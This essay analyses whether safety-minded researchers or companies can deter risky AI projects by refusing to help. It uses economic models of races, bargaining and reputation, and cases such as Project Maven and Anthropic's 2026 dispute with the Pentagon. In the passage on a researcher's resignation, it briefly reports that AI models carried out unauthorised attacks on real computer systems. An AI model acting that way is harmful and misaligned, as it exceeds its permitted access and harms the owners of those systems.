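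In their model, an entrepreneur asks a bank to fund a project that may be good or poor. The entrepreneur knows which it is, but the bank finds out only after lending. A good project costs 1 unit and finishes in one period. A poor project needs a second period and a second unit. Suppose a finished poor project returns 1.5 to the bank and gives the entrepreneur private benefits worth 0.3, such as perks and a better reputation. The total benefit of 1.8 is less than the cost of 2, so nobody should start it. But once the bank has spent the first unit, it can spend another and get back 1.5, or stop and get nothing. It pays for the second period and loses 0.5 instead of 1. An entrepreneur with a poor project foresees this and applies for the loan.

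If the bank could commit to stopping, an entrepreneur who would lose 0.2 from an abandoned project wouldn't apply. Dewatripont and Maskin show that smaller banks can make such a commitment believable. A bank with only 1 unit to lend would need a second bank to pay for the second period. The second bank can't see how well the first has monitored the project, and it wants a share of the return. That leaves less for the first bank, so it monitors less and the project is worth less. If the expected return falls to 0.9, a second loan would lose money, so an entrepreneur with a poor project expects no rescue and doesn't apply.

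| | Samaritan's dilemma | Soft budget constraint | AI project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who moves first | A recipient chooses whether to work | An entrepreneur chooses whether to seek a loan for a poor project | A founder chooses whether to start |
| Who may help later | A donor | A bank or the state | Safety-minded researchers, companies or funders |
| Why they help | They prefer giving to refusing | They recover part of their loss | They reduce the risk of a disaster that would hit them too |
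| What happens if they refuse | The recipient goes without | The project ends | The project continues with more risk |

The most important difference, shown in the last row, is that a bank can end a project by refusing a second loan, while safety researchers usually can't end one by staying away. The bank's refusal therefore deters any entrepreneur who would lose from an abandoned project, but the researchers' refusal deters a founder only if the founder cares enough about the added risk. The bank also chose to make the first loan, whereas safety researchers may have opposed the project from the beginning and had no power to stop others from funding it.

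Small banks find it hard to rescue a project because they have to pool their money. Spreading help among many people probably has the opposite effect in AI, because safety researchers can each accept a job without the others' agreement. This makes help easier to get and refusal harder to organise.

Dewatripont and Maskin also show that a funder who cares about everyone's welfare, including the entrepreneur's, is even more willing than a profit-seeking bank to pay to finish a project. Suppose finishing takes one more unit of funding and would return 0.9 to the funder and 0.3 to the entrepreneur. The bank refuses because it would lose money, but the public-spirited funder pays because the total return is 1.2. Similarly, people who care about everyone an AI disaster would harm have more reason to help than people who care only about themselves, so a founder can count on them more.

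The other result is that small banks' toughness also deters good entrepreneurs from choosing slow but very profitable projects, because these need a second loan too. An AI safety community that could never help anyone might similarly put off a careful founder who needed its help, while a reckless founder went ahead without it.

### When a rival's safety work counts

Neither of these precedents indicates how much less careful an AI developer might become. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models something fairly close to this. Two states race to build a dangerous technology, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. The model builds on Armstrong and colleagues' model, and safety levels, payoffs and enmity (*e*) work the same way in both.

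Emery-Xu and colleagues change two of the older model's assumptions. First, the state with the better performance (its capability minus its safety level) is more likely to win but isn't certain to. The decisiveness of the race, *m*, determines how much a small lead matters. Second, the loser's safety level can also affect the chance of disaster. The overall chance of safety is *γ* times the winner's safety level plus (1 − *γ*) times the loser's, with *γ* between 0.5 and 1.

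*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), an earlier draft that covers companies as well as states, discusses which values of *γ* are realistic. If one developer suddenly discovers an algorithm that gives it transformative AI, the losers' systems may be fairly harmless, and *γ* is close to 1. If progress is more gradual, the losers will also have powerful systems when the race ends, and with two developers *γ* is closer to 0.5.

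The states may know both capabilities, only their own, or neither. If they know neither, they choose the same safety level, and the chance of disaster is

1 − *μ*[*γ* + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *e*)] / (2*eD*),

or zero if this is negative. *D* rises from 0 towards 1 as the race becomes more decisive. The part in square brackets measures how much a state gains from its own care. It expects to win half the time, and then its care has a weight of *γ*. It loses the other half, and then its care has a weight of only 1 − *γ* and protects a rival's victory that is worth only 1 − *e*.

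Emery-Xu and colleagues use a *μ* of 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9 in their main simulations. With those values, the formula gives these chances of disaster.

| Loser's share of overall safety (1 − *γ*) | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | Better performer always wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% | 20% |
| 25% | 23% | 31% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Giving the loser a larger share makes the race more dangerous in every column, mainly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own care and so takes less care. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to air pollution. Countries have cut sulphur emissions much more than nitrogen oxide emissions since 1985, because more of the benefit of cutting sulphur stays within the country. When states know their own capabilities, the danger also rises because the loser is likely to be the less capable state, which tends to cut more corners, and a larger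 share gives its choices more weight. The risk also rises with the loser's share in simulations where both capabilities are known. The 2022 draft found that this pattern reverses if the loser counts for more than half, but describes that case as unrealistic.

The model is about safety work by a rival, which is similar but not identical to later help from an outsider. Increasing the loser's share adds no safety work and only moves weight from the winner's choices to the loser's. An outside helper adds something the project didn't have, so the table probably exaggerates the danger of accepting help. The effect also depends heavily on enmity. If *e* is 0.5 instead of 0.9, the chance of disaster is zero everywhere in the table. Two developers who cared mainly about avoiding disaster would therefore have little reason to shirk, though one careful developer can't count on its rival having the same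 priority.

The model also can't show whether expected help encourages people to start, because Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both states are in the race. They suggest that future work could let states stay out. Their results therefore support only the claim about care, and in the example of the founder and the researchers, the change in care did much less harm than the decision to start.

### Sharing safety knowledge, for a price

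In a summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager suggest that when losers of the race can cause a disaster, policymakers should concentrate on the most capable developers and give them reasons not to neglect safety. One way would be to share safety knowledge with the developer most likely to win, which could make it easier for that developer to be careful. But a developer that expects this help may do less safety research of its own while it waits.

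A possible answer is to make the leader pay for the help. Companies would then have a reason to invest in safety early, since they could sell what they learned if they fell behind. This depends on one company's safety research being useful to another, which is less likely if their systems are very different.

A high enough price for help could also discourage people from starting, even if the group would go on to provide it. In the example, help is worth 60 to the founder once the project exists. If the group charges 55, the founder will accept, because a gain of 5 is better than the 0 from going without help. But a founder who expects this price before starting will stay out, because staying out is worth 10.

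The group may struggle to convince a founder that it will insist on its price, because it would rather help for nothing than refuse. A founder who knows this can hold out for a discount. Some of what a founder gains is also hard to charge for. In Dewatripont and Maskin's model, the bank has all the bargaining power and takes the whole financial return from a poor project, but the entrepreneur still applies for the loan because the bank can't take the private benefits. An AI founder may similarly value fame or influence, which the group can't take by charging a fee. Charging for help might deter investors more effectively, since they are mostly interested in money.

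### Rewarding a rival for staying out

Help can also discourage people from competing if they receive it only while they stay out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a bargain of this kind between two states. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries with civilian nuclear technology, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from acquiring nuclear weapons.

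In the model, one of two states is ahead in AI, and each decides in every period whether to do research. Research costs money and may cause an accident that hurts both. Any discovery might be transformative AI, which brings the winner a lasting benefit and the loser lasting harm. Under the bargain, the state that is behind does no research. Each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the other state an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either side cheats, the bargain ends and they go back to competing.

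If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, a state that is far enough behind will stay out of the race, sometimes without any bargain. Stafford and Trager call this the "Hopeless Laggard" effect. When ordinary advances are more valuable and the stakes of transformative AI are high, they describe a "Goldilocks" effect, in which the bargain may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, a state that is one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. At a gap of two, both sides accept the bargain. At three or more, the leader no longer considers the other state enough of a threat to share anything.

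If the harm from losing is 1 per period instead of 4 in the same example, the bargain fails at every gap. The state behind would be willing to stay out, but the leader doesn't fear a race enough to give anything up to avoid one. So reducing the harm from losing, which usually makes a race safer, can also remove the leader's reason to share.

Cash often works less well than shared technology at persuading another state not to race. A state that receives a single large payment can take the money and carry on with its research. With regular payments, the leader can pull further ahead until it can stop paying without much fear of a race. If the other state foresees this, it will start racing before the payments stop, and a leader that expects this may never begin paying. Sharing technology keeps the other state able to compete, so the leader has a continuing reason to keep its word. Stafford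 and Trager find that such bargains can sometimes survive even if the leader can't tell whether the other state is secretly doing research.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives some support to the idea that help encourages countries to start. When the United States and the Soviet Union drafted it, many countries objected to giving up nuclear weapons for nothing, so the final version promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. But Stafford and Trager also report evidence that countries receiving civilian nuclear assistance are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and eventually acquire them. One of the same studies found that countries that joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Help may therefore have encouraged the projects it was supposed to prevent, while joining the treaty discouraged them. These are correlations, and countries that already wanted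 weapons may have been keener to get assistance.

The bargain is harder to apply to people who might found AI companies, because a leading developer can negotiate with one known rival but can't identify and reward every potential founder. If it rewarded only those who looked threatening, an ambitious founder would have a reason to become threatening to get the reward.

### What founders expected

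OpenAI's founding emails contain some direct evidence about expected help, since they show that Altman was thinking from the beginning about recruits and what would attract them. In May 2015, before the company existed, he wrote to Elon Musk proposing what he called a Manhattan Project for AI. He thought "we could get many of the top ~50 to work on it", according to the email quoted in the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025). He suggested a nonprofit structure with startup-like pay.

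An email from the following month, published by The Decoder, comes closer to being evidence about help from safety-minded people. Altman told Musk that Musk's public support would be "really helpful for recruiting" even if Musk couldn't spend time on the project. Musk was already worried about AI, so Altman was asking a safety-minded person for help before starting, and he expected Musk's reputation to bring in others. Altman also planned to release a letter about safety regulation only after the project was under way.

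But the emails don't show that Altman would have given up without safety-minded recruits. He presumably used "top ~50" to mean the best AI researchers, whatever they thought about extinction. He also wrote that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. A founder who believes this has a strong reason to start even if the most worried researchers refuse. Altman could hardly have started without any top researchers, so the emails are much better evidence that he counted on recruiting them than that he counted on recruiting safety-minded ones.

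OpenAI's early funding is similarly ambiguous. As a nonprofit, it raised $130.5 million from donors who, according to the open letter, believed in its mission to benefit humanity. Those donations don't show that the founders started because they expected the money. By 2019 the company said it needed billions, and it turned to investors.

The evidence about Anthropic is thinner still. Its founders came from OpenAI and were safety-minded, so they didn't have to guess whether such people would work on advanced AI. Amodei's statement that many recruits joined because of particular responsible practices is about the period after the company was founded. But Anthropic's history suggests another way help can lead to new projects. People who join one company to make it safer gain experience, colleagues and a reputation that they can later use to found a competitor.

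Better evidence would come from people who considered founding an AI company but decided against it after learning that safety researchers wouldn't join. OpenAI and Anthropic can't provide this evidence because their founders went ahead. Anyone who was deterred probably left few public records, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that this is rare. For now, the claim that expected help encourages people to start AI projects depends mostly on the economic models.

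## Can those who refuse be replaced?

A founder may not need safety-minded researchers if others will do most of what they would have done. In the worked example, the group's help raises the chance of safety from 0.5 to 0.8. If others supply a fraction *r* of that benefit, the chance of safety after a refusal is 0.5 + 0.3*r*. The founder starts only if this chance is above 0.55, so refusal deters the founder only when *r* is at most one-sixth. Even a weak replacement team that provided a fifth of the group's benefit would make starting worth 12 to the founder, compared with 10 for staying out.

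| Share of the benefit that others supply (*r*) | Chance of safety after refusal | Founder's payoff from starting | Group's payoff | What refusing costs the group, compared with helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 | −55 | 27 |
| 1/6 | 0.55 | 10 | −50.5 | 22.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.65 | 30 | −41.5 | 13.5 |
| 9/10 | 0.77 | 54 | −30.7 | 2.7 |

The last column implies that the easier the group is to replace, the less it loses by refusing. Its threat to refuse therefore becomes more credible, but the founder stops caring about it at the same time.

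The group's promise to refuse also has to be more believable if its members can be replaced. With no replacements, the founder stays out if refusal looks at least 83% certain. If others would supply a tenth of the benefit, refusal has to look about 93% certain.

### Skill, care and legitimacy

When people refuse to help, a project can lose skill, care and legitimacy, and it may be able to replace some of these but not others. Skill is the ability to make the system work. Care means checking the system, limiting its use and being willing to stop when something looks dangerous. Legitimacy is the reassurance that investors, customers, politicians and future recruits get from seeing respected people involved.

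The worked example assumes that the founder wants care. A founder who wants only skill can hire equally skilled engineers who don't worry about extinction, and the public bears the extra risk. A refusal can therefore fail as a threat even if nobody replaces the refusers' care, the most valuable thing they had to offer.

Legitimacy is harder to buy elsewhere, because hiring someone equally clever doesn't restore lost trust.

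### Four refusals

In the four cases below, the refusers withheld different combinations of these things. None of their refusals stopped the work they objected to. But a refusal can also delay a project, change its terms or change public debate, and the cases differ a good deal in these effects.

| Case | Who refused | What they wanted | Who filled the gap | What happened to the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
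| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1985–86 | About 6,500 academic scientists and engineers | No university research for the programme | Other academics, weapons laboratories and defence companies | Its budget grew, but by less than the president wanted |
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter and about a dozen resigned | Google to leave Maven and stay out of warfare technology | Palantir and other contractors | Google left, and Maven expanded |
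| Pentagon dispute, 2026 | Anthropic | No use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare | OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and others | The Pentagon changed suppliers in about seven months |
| Resignation, September 2026 | One Anthropic researcher | Public attention to the danger | Presumably colleagues | Anthropic and OpenAI kept developing stronger models |

These are all public refusals of work already under way, so we can learn little from them about founders who quietly gave up because they couldn't recruit the people they wanted.

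### The physicists' pledge

President Ronald Reagan announced in 1983 that the United States would try to develop a defence against nuclear missiles. The resulting programme was the Strategic Defense Initiative, which its critics called Star Wars. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to pledge not to seek or accept money from the programme. By May 1986 about 6,500 people had signed, including more than half of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments. The signatories thought the defence wouldn't work as advertised and that trying to build it would speed up the arms race.

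The skills of researchers who refused were fairly easy to replace. Weapons laboratories and defence companies did most of the work, and the programme's officials said they had far more applications from academics than they could fund. Those who signed the pledge aimed more to deny the programme legitimacy. They warned that researchers who took the money would lend their universities' names to the programme while its officials were seeking support in Congress. James Ionson, who ran the programme's research office for new science, had likewise said that being able to point to a researcher at MIT gave his office something to sell to Congress.

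Congress raised the programme's budget from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to more than $3 billion in 1987, though it gave Reagan less than he asked for. The pledge may have contributed to the cuts to his requests, but so may the federal deficit and doubts about the technology. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, which included physicists with access to classified research, concluded that it would take a decade or more to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles. This finding probably gave sceptics in Congress a better argument than the pledge did, and it depended on experts who had agreed to examine the programme closely.

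The case is good evidence that a very large refusal can fail to stop a project if the refusers control little of the money or labour. It is much weaker evidence about whether a refusal can delay a project, because nobody knows how much Congress would have spent if the physicists had kept quiet.

### Project Maven

Google's staff were much closer to the work they objected to. Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017, used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google was one of its contractors. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees, roughly one in twenty, signed a letter asking Google to cancel the contract and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen resigned over the contract, so most signatories were protesting, and perhaps hinting that they might leave, but hadn't refused to work.

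In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons but allowed other military work. The protest very likely caused the withdrawal, because Google had been defending the contract a few weeks earlier and had little other reason to give it up.

The staff had leverage because Google could replace the Pentagon as a customer more easily than it could replace a large number of them. Early reports put the contract at about $9 million, a trivial amount for Google, though managers hoped it would lead to much more. Good AI researchers were scarce and could easily find other jobs.

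But the Pentagon was also able to replace Google. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over much of the work. Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* that Maven has now replaced "six, eight, ten" of the systems the military used to analyse data. The protest may have delayed Maven a little in 2018 and 2019, but there is no sign of a lasting delay.

Even the change in Google's own terms did not last. In February 2025 the company dropped the pledge not to work on weapons that its staff had won in 2018, less than seven years earlier, just as military AI was becoming far more capable. In May 2026 Google was one of eight companies that agreed to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

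### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The third case also involves Maven. The military used Anthropic's model, Claude, to analyse intelligence data through Maven, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that lawmakers hadn't anticipated the mass surveillance AI would make possible, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another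 supplier if it preferred one.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said many other vendors had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies that might let an adversary sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing industry in the national interest, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without restrictions.

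The two threats point to different beliefs about *r*. A customer who can easily go elsewhere doesn't need to compel a supplier. The Pentagon probably expected to find other suppliers eventually, but Anthropic was hard to replace within a week and much easier to replace within a year. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) had reported a few days earlier that Claude was the only model available on the military's classified systems. OpenAI, Google and xAI had models on its unclassified systems and had already lifted their usual safeguards there.

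Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, with up to six months for those that needed time to switch. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told military contractors to stop all business with the company, including business unrelated to the military. Anthropic sued in two courts. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the company presented evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

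The results in court have been mixed. In August the district court in California ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, though it stressed that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked. In September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a supply chain risk designation made under a different law (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to keep it from doing work the Pentagon considered necessary. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, and the case was still open in November.

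In the worked example, refusal harms the group only because the project becomes more dangerous. In this case, the government also imposed a large penalty. Other companies thinking of refusing now have to consider whether they could survive the same treatment, which depends partly on how the appeal ends.

Within hours of the designation, OpenAI announced a deal for classified use (Kahn, 2026). By 1 May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, "for lawful operational use" (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026). Some staff at OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers still took its place. Anthropic's refusal, which was meant to restrain one use of AI, also helped bring new, smaller companies into the business. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*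 (Stone, 2026) describes defence startups suddenly getting calls from generals and wealthy investors.

The replacement took a little longer than the six months Trump had allowed, which ran out in late August. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that Maven had moved months before. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, also quotes him as saying that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster. Michael is not a neutral judge, since he negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memorandum that justified its designation. But even if he exaggerates, the replacements were evidently good enough for the Pentagon to finish the move.

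The military also kept using Claude during those months. The court found that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model after supplying it. A company that refuses can withhold its next model but can't easily take back one it has already supplied, so the Pentagon had time to look for replacements without losing Claude.

**Anthropic's rivals replaced its skill but not its care.** As publicly described, their agreements set no limit beyond the law, though some may have negotiated safeguards of their own. OpenAI reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. It's also unclear how much protection Anthropic's restrictions had given, because they existed only in a contract and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the military used Claude. If Anthropic had given in, the Pentagon would have had Claude without the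 two restrictions. Its refusal kept Claude out of the two restricted uses, but the Pentagon has other models and may use them for the same purposes.

Anthropic's experience with Mythos suggests that a better product would have given it more power. The company announced the new model in April and offered it to government partners for defending computer systems. Officials who supposedly considered Anthropic a threat to national security were soon discussing how to work with it, and the court noted reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Agencies seem to have been more willing to overlook the ban when Anthropic had something they badly wanted, but the company still didn't win back the two restrictions.

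The next company to refuse will probably have less power than Anthropic did. Michael told CNBC in May that the Pentagon had learned it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". The Pentagon now has several suppliers for the same work, and in August it added two more models to its general AI platform (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). An unsuccessful refusal can raise *r* for everyone who refuses later.

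### The resignation of September 2026

Jacob Coxon had almost no power of this kind. He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. A researcher who has been at a company for four months is unlikely to be hard to replace, and the companies' work continued. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that on 28 August OpenAI had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. There is no sign that the resignation interrupted the training.

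He mostly withheld legitimacy, at some financial cost. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that he told Axios he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Anthropic was then preparing to go public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but his warning went against his financial interest there too, since a public panic about AI would presumably lower their value.

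He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but thought the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners. Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, supported him publicly and said that employees were more worried the more senior they were. A company can't easily answer one unhappy employee by pointing to the experts who stayed if those experts agree with him.

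The evidence that Coxon's resignation affected public debate is strong, because attention rose within hours and people were sharing his own post. Its effect on the companies is harder to judge. Several chief executives endorsed a slowdown in the following days, but more than 1,300 employees had already asked in July for ways to slow AI down, and models from both companies had recently carried out unauthorised attacks on real computer systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks think that the executives' statements added to the attention Coxon had attracted, so the influence ran in both directions. OpenAI is also holding off its sale of shares this year while it works on safety, according to ABC News, but the resignation may not be the reason, because Nolan had reported on 9 September that the sale was already slipping towards next year.

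Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings over the previous few years, and most got far less attention. Coxon left a company with a reputation for caution, at a time when people were already alarmed. Someone deciding whether to resign today should expect a typical result, which is probably that a few news stories appear and somebody else takes the job.

### How far behind the replacements are

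A refuser is hard to replace only if the next-best supplier is clearly worse. In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI are so close that a customer that loses one can get nearly the same thing from the other. Michael made this point about the Pentagon's position when he said the leader changes every month, perhaps every week.

Most of the seven-month delay in the Pentagon case probably came from moving software and getting approvals, since any gap between the models is much shorter. Such delays depend on how deeply a customer has built a product into its systems, and they shrink once the customer learns to keep several suppliers ready. Refusing early, before anyone depends on the product, would cause less disruption, but the refuser would also lose less because it would have no existing contracts.

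If all the leading developers jointly refused the same work, *r* would instead depend on the developers behind them. If those developers were six months behind, a customer could use a model six months out of date immediately, or wait six months for one as good as today's best. The refusal would set the customer back by at most six months, and possibly less if the refusers' staff moved to companies that were still willing to do the work. Chinese projects limit Amodei's slowdown among democracies in the same way.

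The small gaps affect founders differently. A new founder can't rent a leading research team from a rival the way the Pentagon can switch from Claude to ChatGPT. If nearly all the people able to train a leading model refused to join new companies, a founder might find them very hard to replace. But many of those people don't share the refusers' worries, and investors have shown they will pay enormous sums for those willing to join.

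### When AI does the research

A company might also replace the people who refuse with AI, which already helps to build its own successors. The more of the research AI does, the less a company has to fear from staff leaving.

A simple economic model shows how much less. Suppose research output is *H*^(1−*a*) × *A*^*a*, where *H* is the amount of human work, *A* is the amount of AI work and *a* is the weight of AI in the research, between 0 and 1. The formula treats people and AI as partial substitutes for each other. If some of the staff leave and the AI stays, this much of the research output remains:

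| Weight of AI (*a*) | Half the staff leave | Nine in ten leave |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 63% |
| 0.95 | 97% | 89% |

When AI has no part in the research, losing half the staff halves the output. When AI has a weight of 0.8, the company loses only about an eighth. It could lose nine-tenths of its researchers and still keep a larger share of its output than a company without AI that lost half. In 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and a threat like that would be much less frightening to such a company.

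The opposite assumption is that people are a bottleneck. If somebody has to choose every problem and check every answer, AI can't make up for missing staff, and losing half of them still halves the output. Anthropic's experiment on supervising stronger models partly supports both assumptions. The AI agents did far better than the two people, but people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it. For now, a strike by the people who make those decisions would probably reduce output much more than the table suggests. Losing only the staff who carry out routine experiments might have very little effect.

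AI also makes it harder to organise a refusal that leaves posts empty. In the earlier example, a project needed 10 researchers and 100 people could do the work, so 91 had to refuse before a post stayed empty. If AI reduces the number of researchers needed to 2, 99 have to refuse. But fewer than 100 people may be able to direct a large team of AI agents well. If only 5 could, 4 refusals would be enough to leave a post empty, and 4 people can agree much more easily than 91.

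Safety researchers can't assume that AI won't replace them too. Anthropic's experiment used an alignment problem, and if AI can do most work of that kind, a company could lose its safety team and still make its models obedient enough to sell. Outsiders might have less reason to trust the results, though, because fewer people would be able to notice a mistake.

The legitimacy that respected scientists give a company is probably the last of their contributions that AI will replace. A model that does the work of a hundred researchers wouldn't reassure a worried senator as they do, and nobody would treat its continued use as evidence that the company is responsible. So staff who want to affect the speed of research by leaving have a reason to act soon, before AI can do their work, while those who mainly want to be heard can wait longer.

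## Will the threat or promise be carried out?

Even irreplaceable people will deter a founder only if the founder expects them to refuse. In the worked example, the founder stays out of the race only if they think the probability of refusal is at least five-sixths.

Other founders may be easier to deter. Someone who valued staying out at 30 instead of 10 would need a 65% chance of safety to go ahead, so the threat would deter them if they thought refusal was 50% likely. A threat that many people doubt may therefore still prevent some projects, mostly those whose founders have good alternatives.

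Once the project exists, refusing leaves the group 27 worse off than helping, so it will refuse only if the penalty for breaking its word is greater than 27. The founder can't see exactly how much the group would mind breaking its word. If the founder thinks the penalty is equally likely to be anything from 0 up to some maximum, that maximum has to be 162 for refusal to look five-sixths certain. The average penalty is then 81, three times what the group would gain by giving in. A founder who knew the size of the penalty would be deterred by one only slightly above 27.

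### Ways to make a threat believable

Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), a founding work on bargaining and deterrence, argues that people can gain power over others by limiting their own choices. An army that has burned the bridge behind it can't retreat, so an enemy who sees the fire has good reason to expect it to fight. People can also stake money or reputation on keeping their word, or hand the decision to someone who is less free to give in.

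| Method | Researcher | Company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up the option to help | Leave the field until the skills go out of date | Sell the computers needed for training | Disable chips that could train frontier models |
| Stake money or standing | Post a bond, or make a public pledge | Owe a payment for any breach | Accept trade penalties for a breach |
| Hand over the decision | Hard, since nobody else can decide where a person works | Let an outside body order a pause | Let an international agency inspect |
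| Bind a group | Sign a pledge that takes effect once enough others have signed | Make a contract with rivals, if competition law allows it | Join a treaty |
| Build a record | Few chances in one career | A new chance with each model | Many agreements, but leaders change |

The most reliable and most drastic way for a researcher to commit to refusing is to leave AI for several years, which removes both the ability to help and any power to threaten. A bond is less drastic, but a project that wants the researcher badly enough can repay the lost money. Some pay packages run to hundreds of millions of dollars, so few researchers could stake a sum that an employer would find hard to repay. An employer can't restore lost respect as easily, so a public pledge may bind a well-known researcher more strongly than a bond.

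Companies can put promises into contracts and founding documents, but they often don't. OpenAI's promise to assist a careful rival, for example, isn't in its certificate of incorporation. Companies also make commitments that would make it harder to pause. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic made computing agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them running for years. A company with such large bills needs the income from new models, so its rivals have reason to doubt that it would pause for long.

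Governments can more easily let others check on them. *Who Can Say No?* points out that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in a 1987 treaty to let each other inspect their missile sites. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew and accused Russia of breaking it. An AI agreement that lasted half as long would be very useful, but inspectors would find it harder to detect a hidden training run than to count missiles.

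### A threat that was cheap to carry out

The most successful threat to leave an AI company worked without a commitment device. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter saying they might move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. He returned within a week, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

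The staff's threat was credible because they would have lost little by carrying it out. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone, and Altman was going to lead the new team there. They could have kept their colleagues, their boss and much the same work, while the board would have been left with a company that had almost no staff. The staff also had a financial stake in Altman's return, since OpenAI had been arranging a sale of employee shares.

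Staff who want to slow AI down have no such place to go, because moving the same work to another company would defeat their purpose. A donor could make leaving easier by guaranteeing salaries at safety organisations to anyone who resigned. That would replace their lost income, but the group in the worked example gives in because it fears the project will be more dangerous without it, and a salary elsewhere would not reduce that fear.

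### Reputation when the decisive case may come only once

The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson showed in 1982 how a little doubt can make an otherwise empty threat work. In their model, a firm faces possible competitors one after another. Fighting a new competitor costs the firm more than giving way, but each competitor thinks there is a small chance that this firm prefers to fight. A firm without that preference then fights the early competitors so that later ones stay unsure whether it has it.

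A group of safety researchers could do the same with a series of founders. If there is some chance that the group objects on principle and will always refuse, an ordinary group can imitate a principled one for a while. Kreps and Wilson's solution, applied to the payoffs in the worked example, shows how large that chance must be to keep out the founder who is deciding now.

| Founders in the series, including the present one | Chance of a principled group needed to deter |
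|---|---|
| 1 | 83% |
| 2 | 69% |
| 5 | 40% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 20 | 3% |

Each extra founder multiplies the required chance by five-sixths. With 20 founders to come, a group that almost everyone suspects of bluffing can still keep the current founder out. But an ordinary group always helps the last founder, because it then has no reputation left to protect. This is a problem if the decisive AGI project is also the last one, because a founder who believes that has no reason to be swayed by what the group did before.

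The table also assumes that the world survives each refusal. In the worked example, a project that gets no help has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, after which a reputation is worthless. Suppose founders come one after another until there is a disaster. Helping two in a row is worth −50.4 to the group, and helping three is worth −68.3. Refusing the first and thereby deterring all the others is worth −55. Refusing is therefore better for the group only if it deters at least two later founders.

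It is much safer to build a record of following through in smaller cases, before a failure could be fatal. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research might help build such a record. But a founder or rival can fairly doubt that someone who kept a promise that delayed them two weeks would keep one that meant losing the race.

### Refusal as punishment

Kreps and Wilson's firm decides each time whether to fight. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) instead examine whether developers who always punish carelessness would do well enough for others to copy them. In their model of the race, developers gradually imitate whoever is more successful. An unsafe developer advances *s* times as fast as a safe one, but has a chance *q* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

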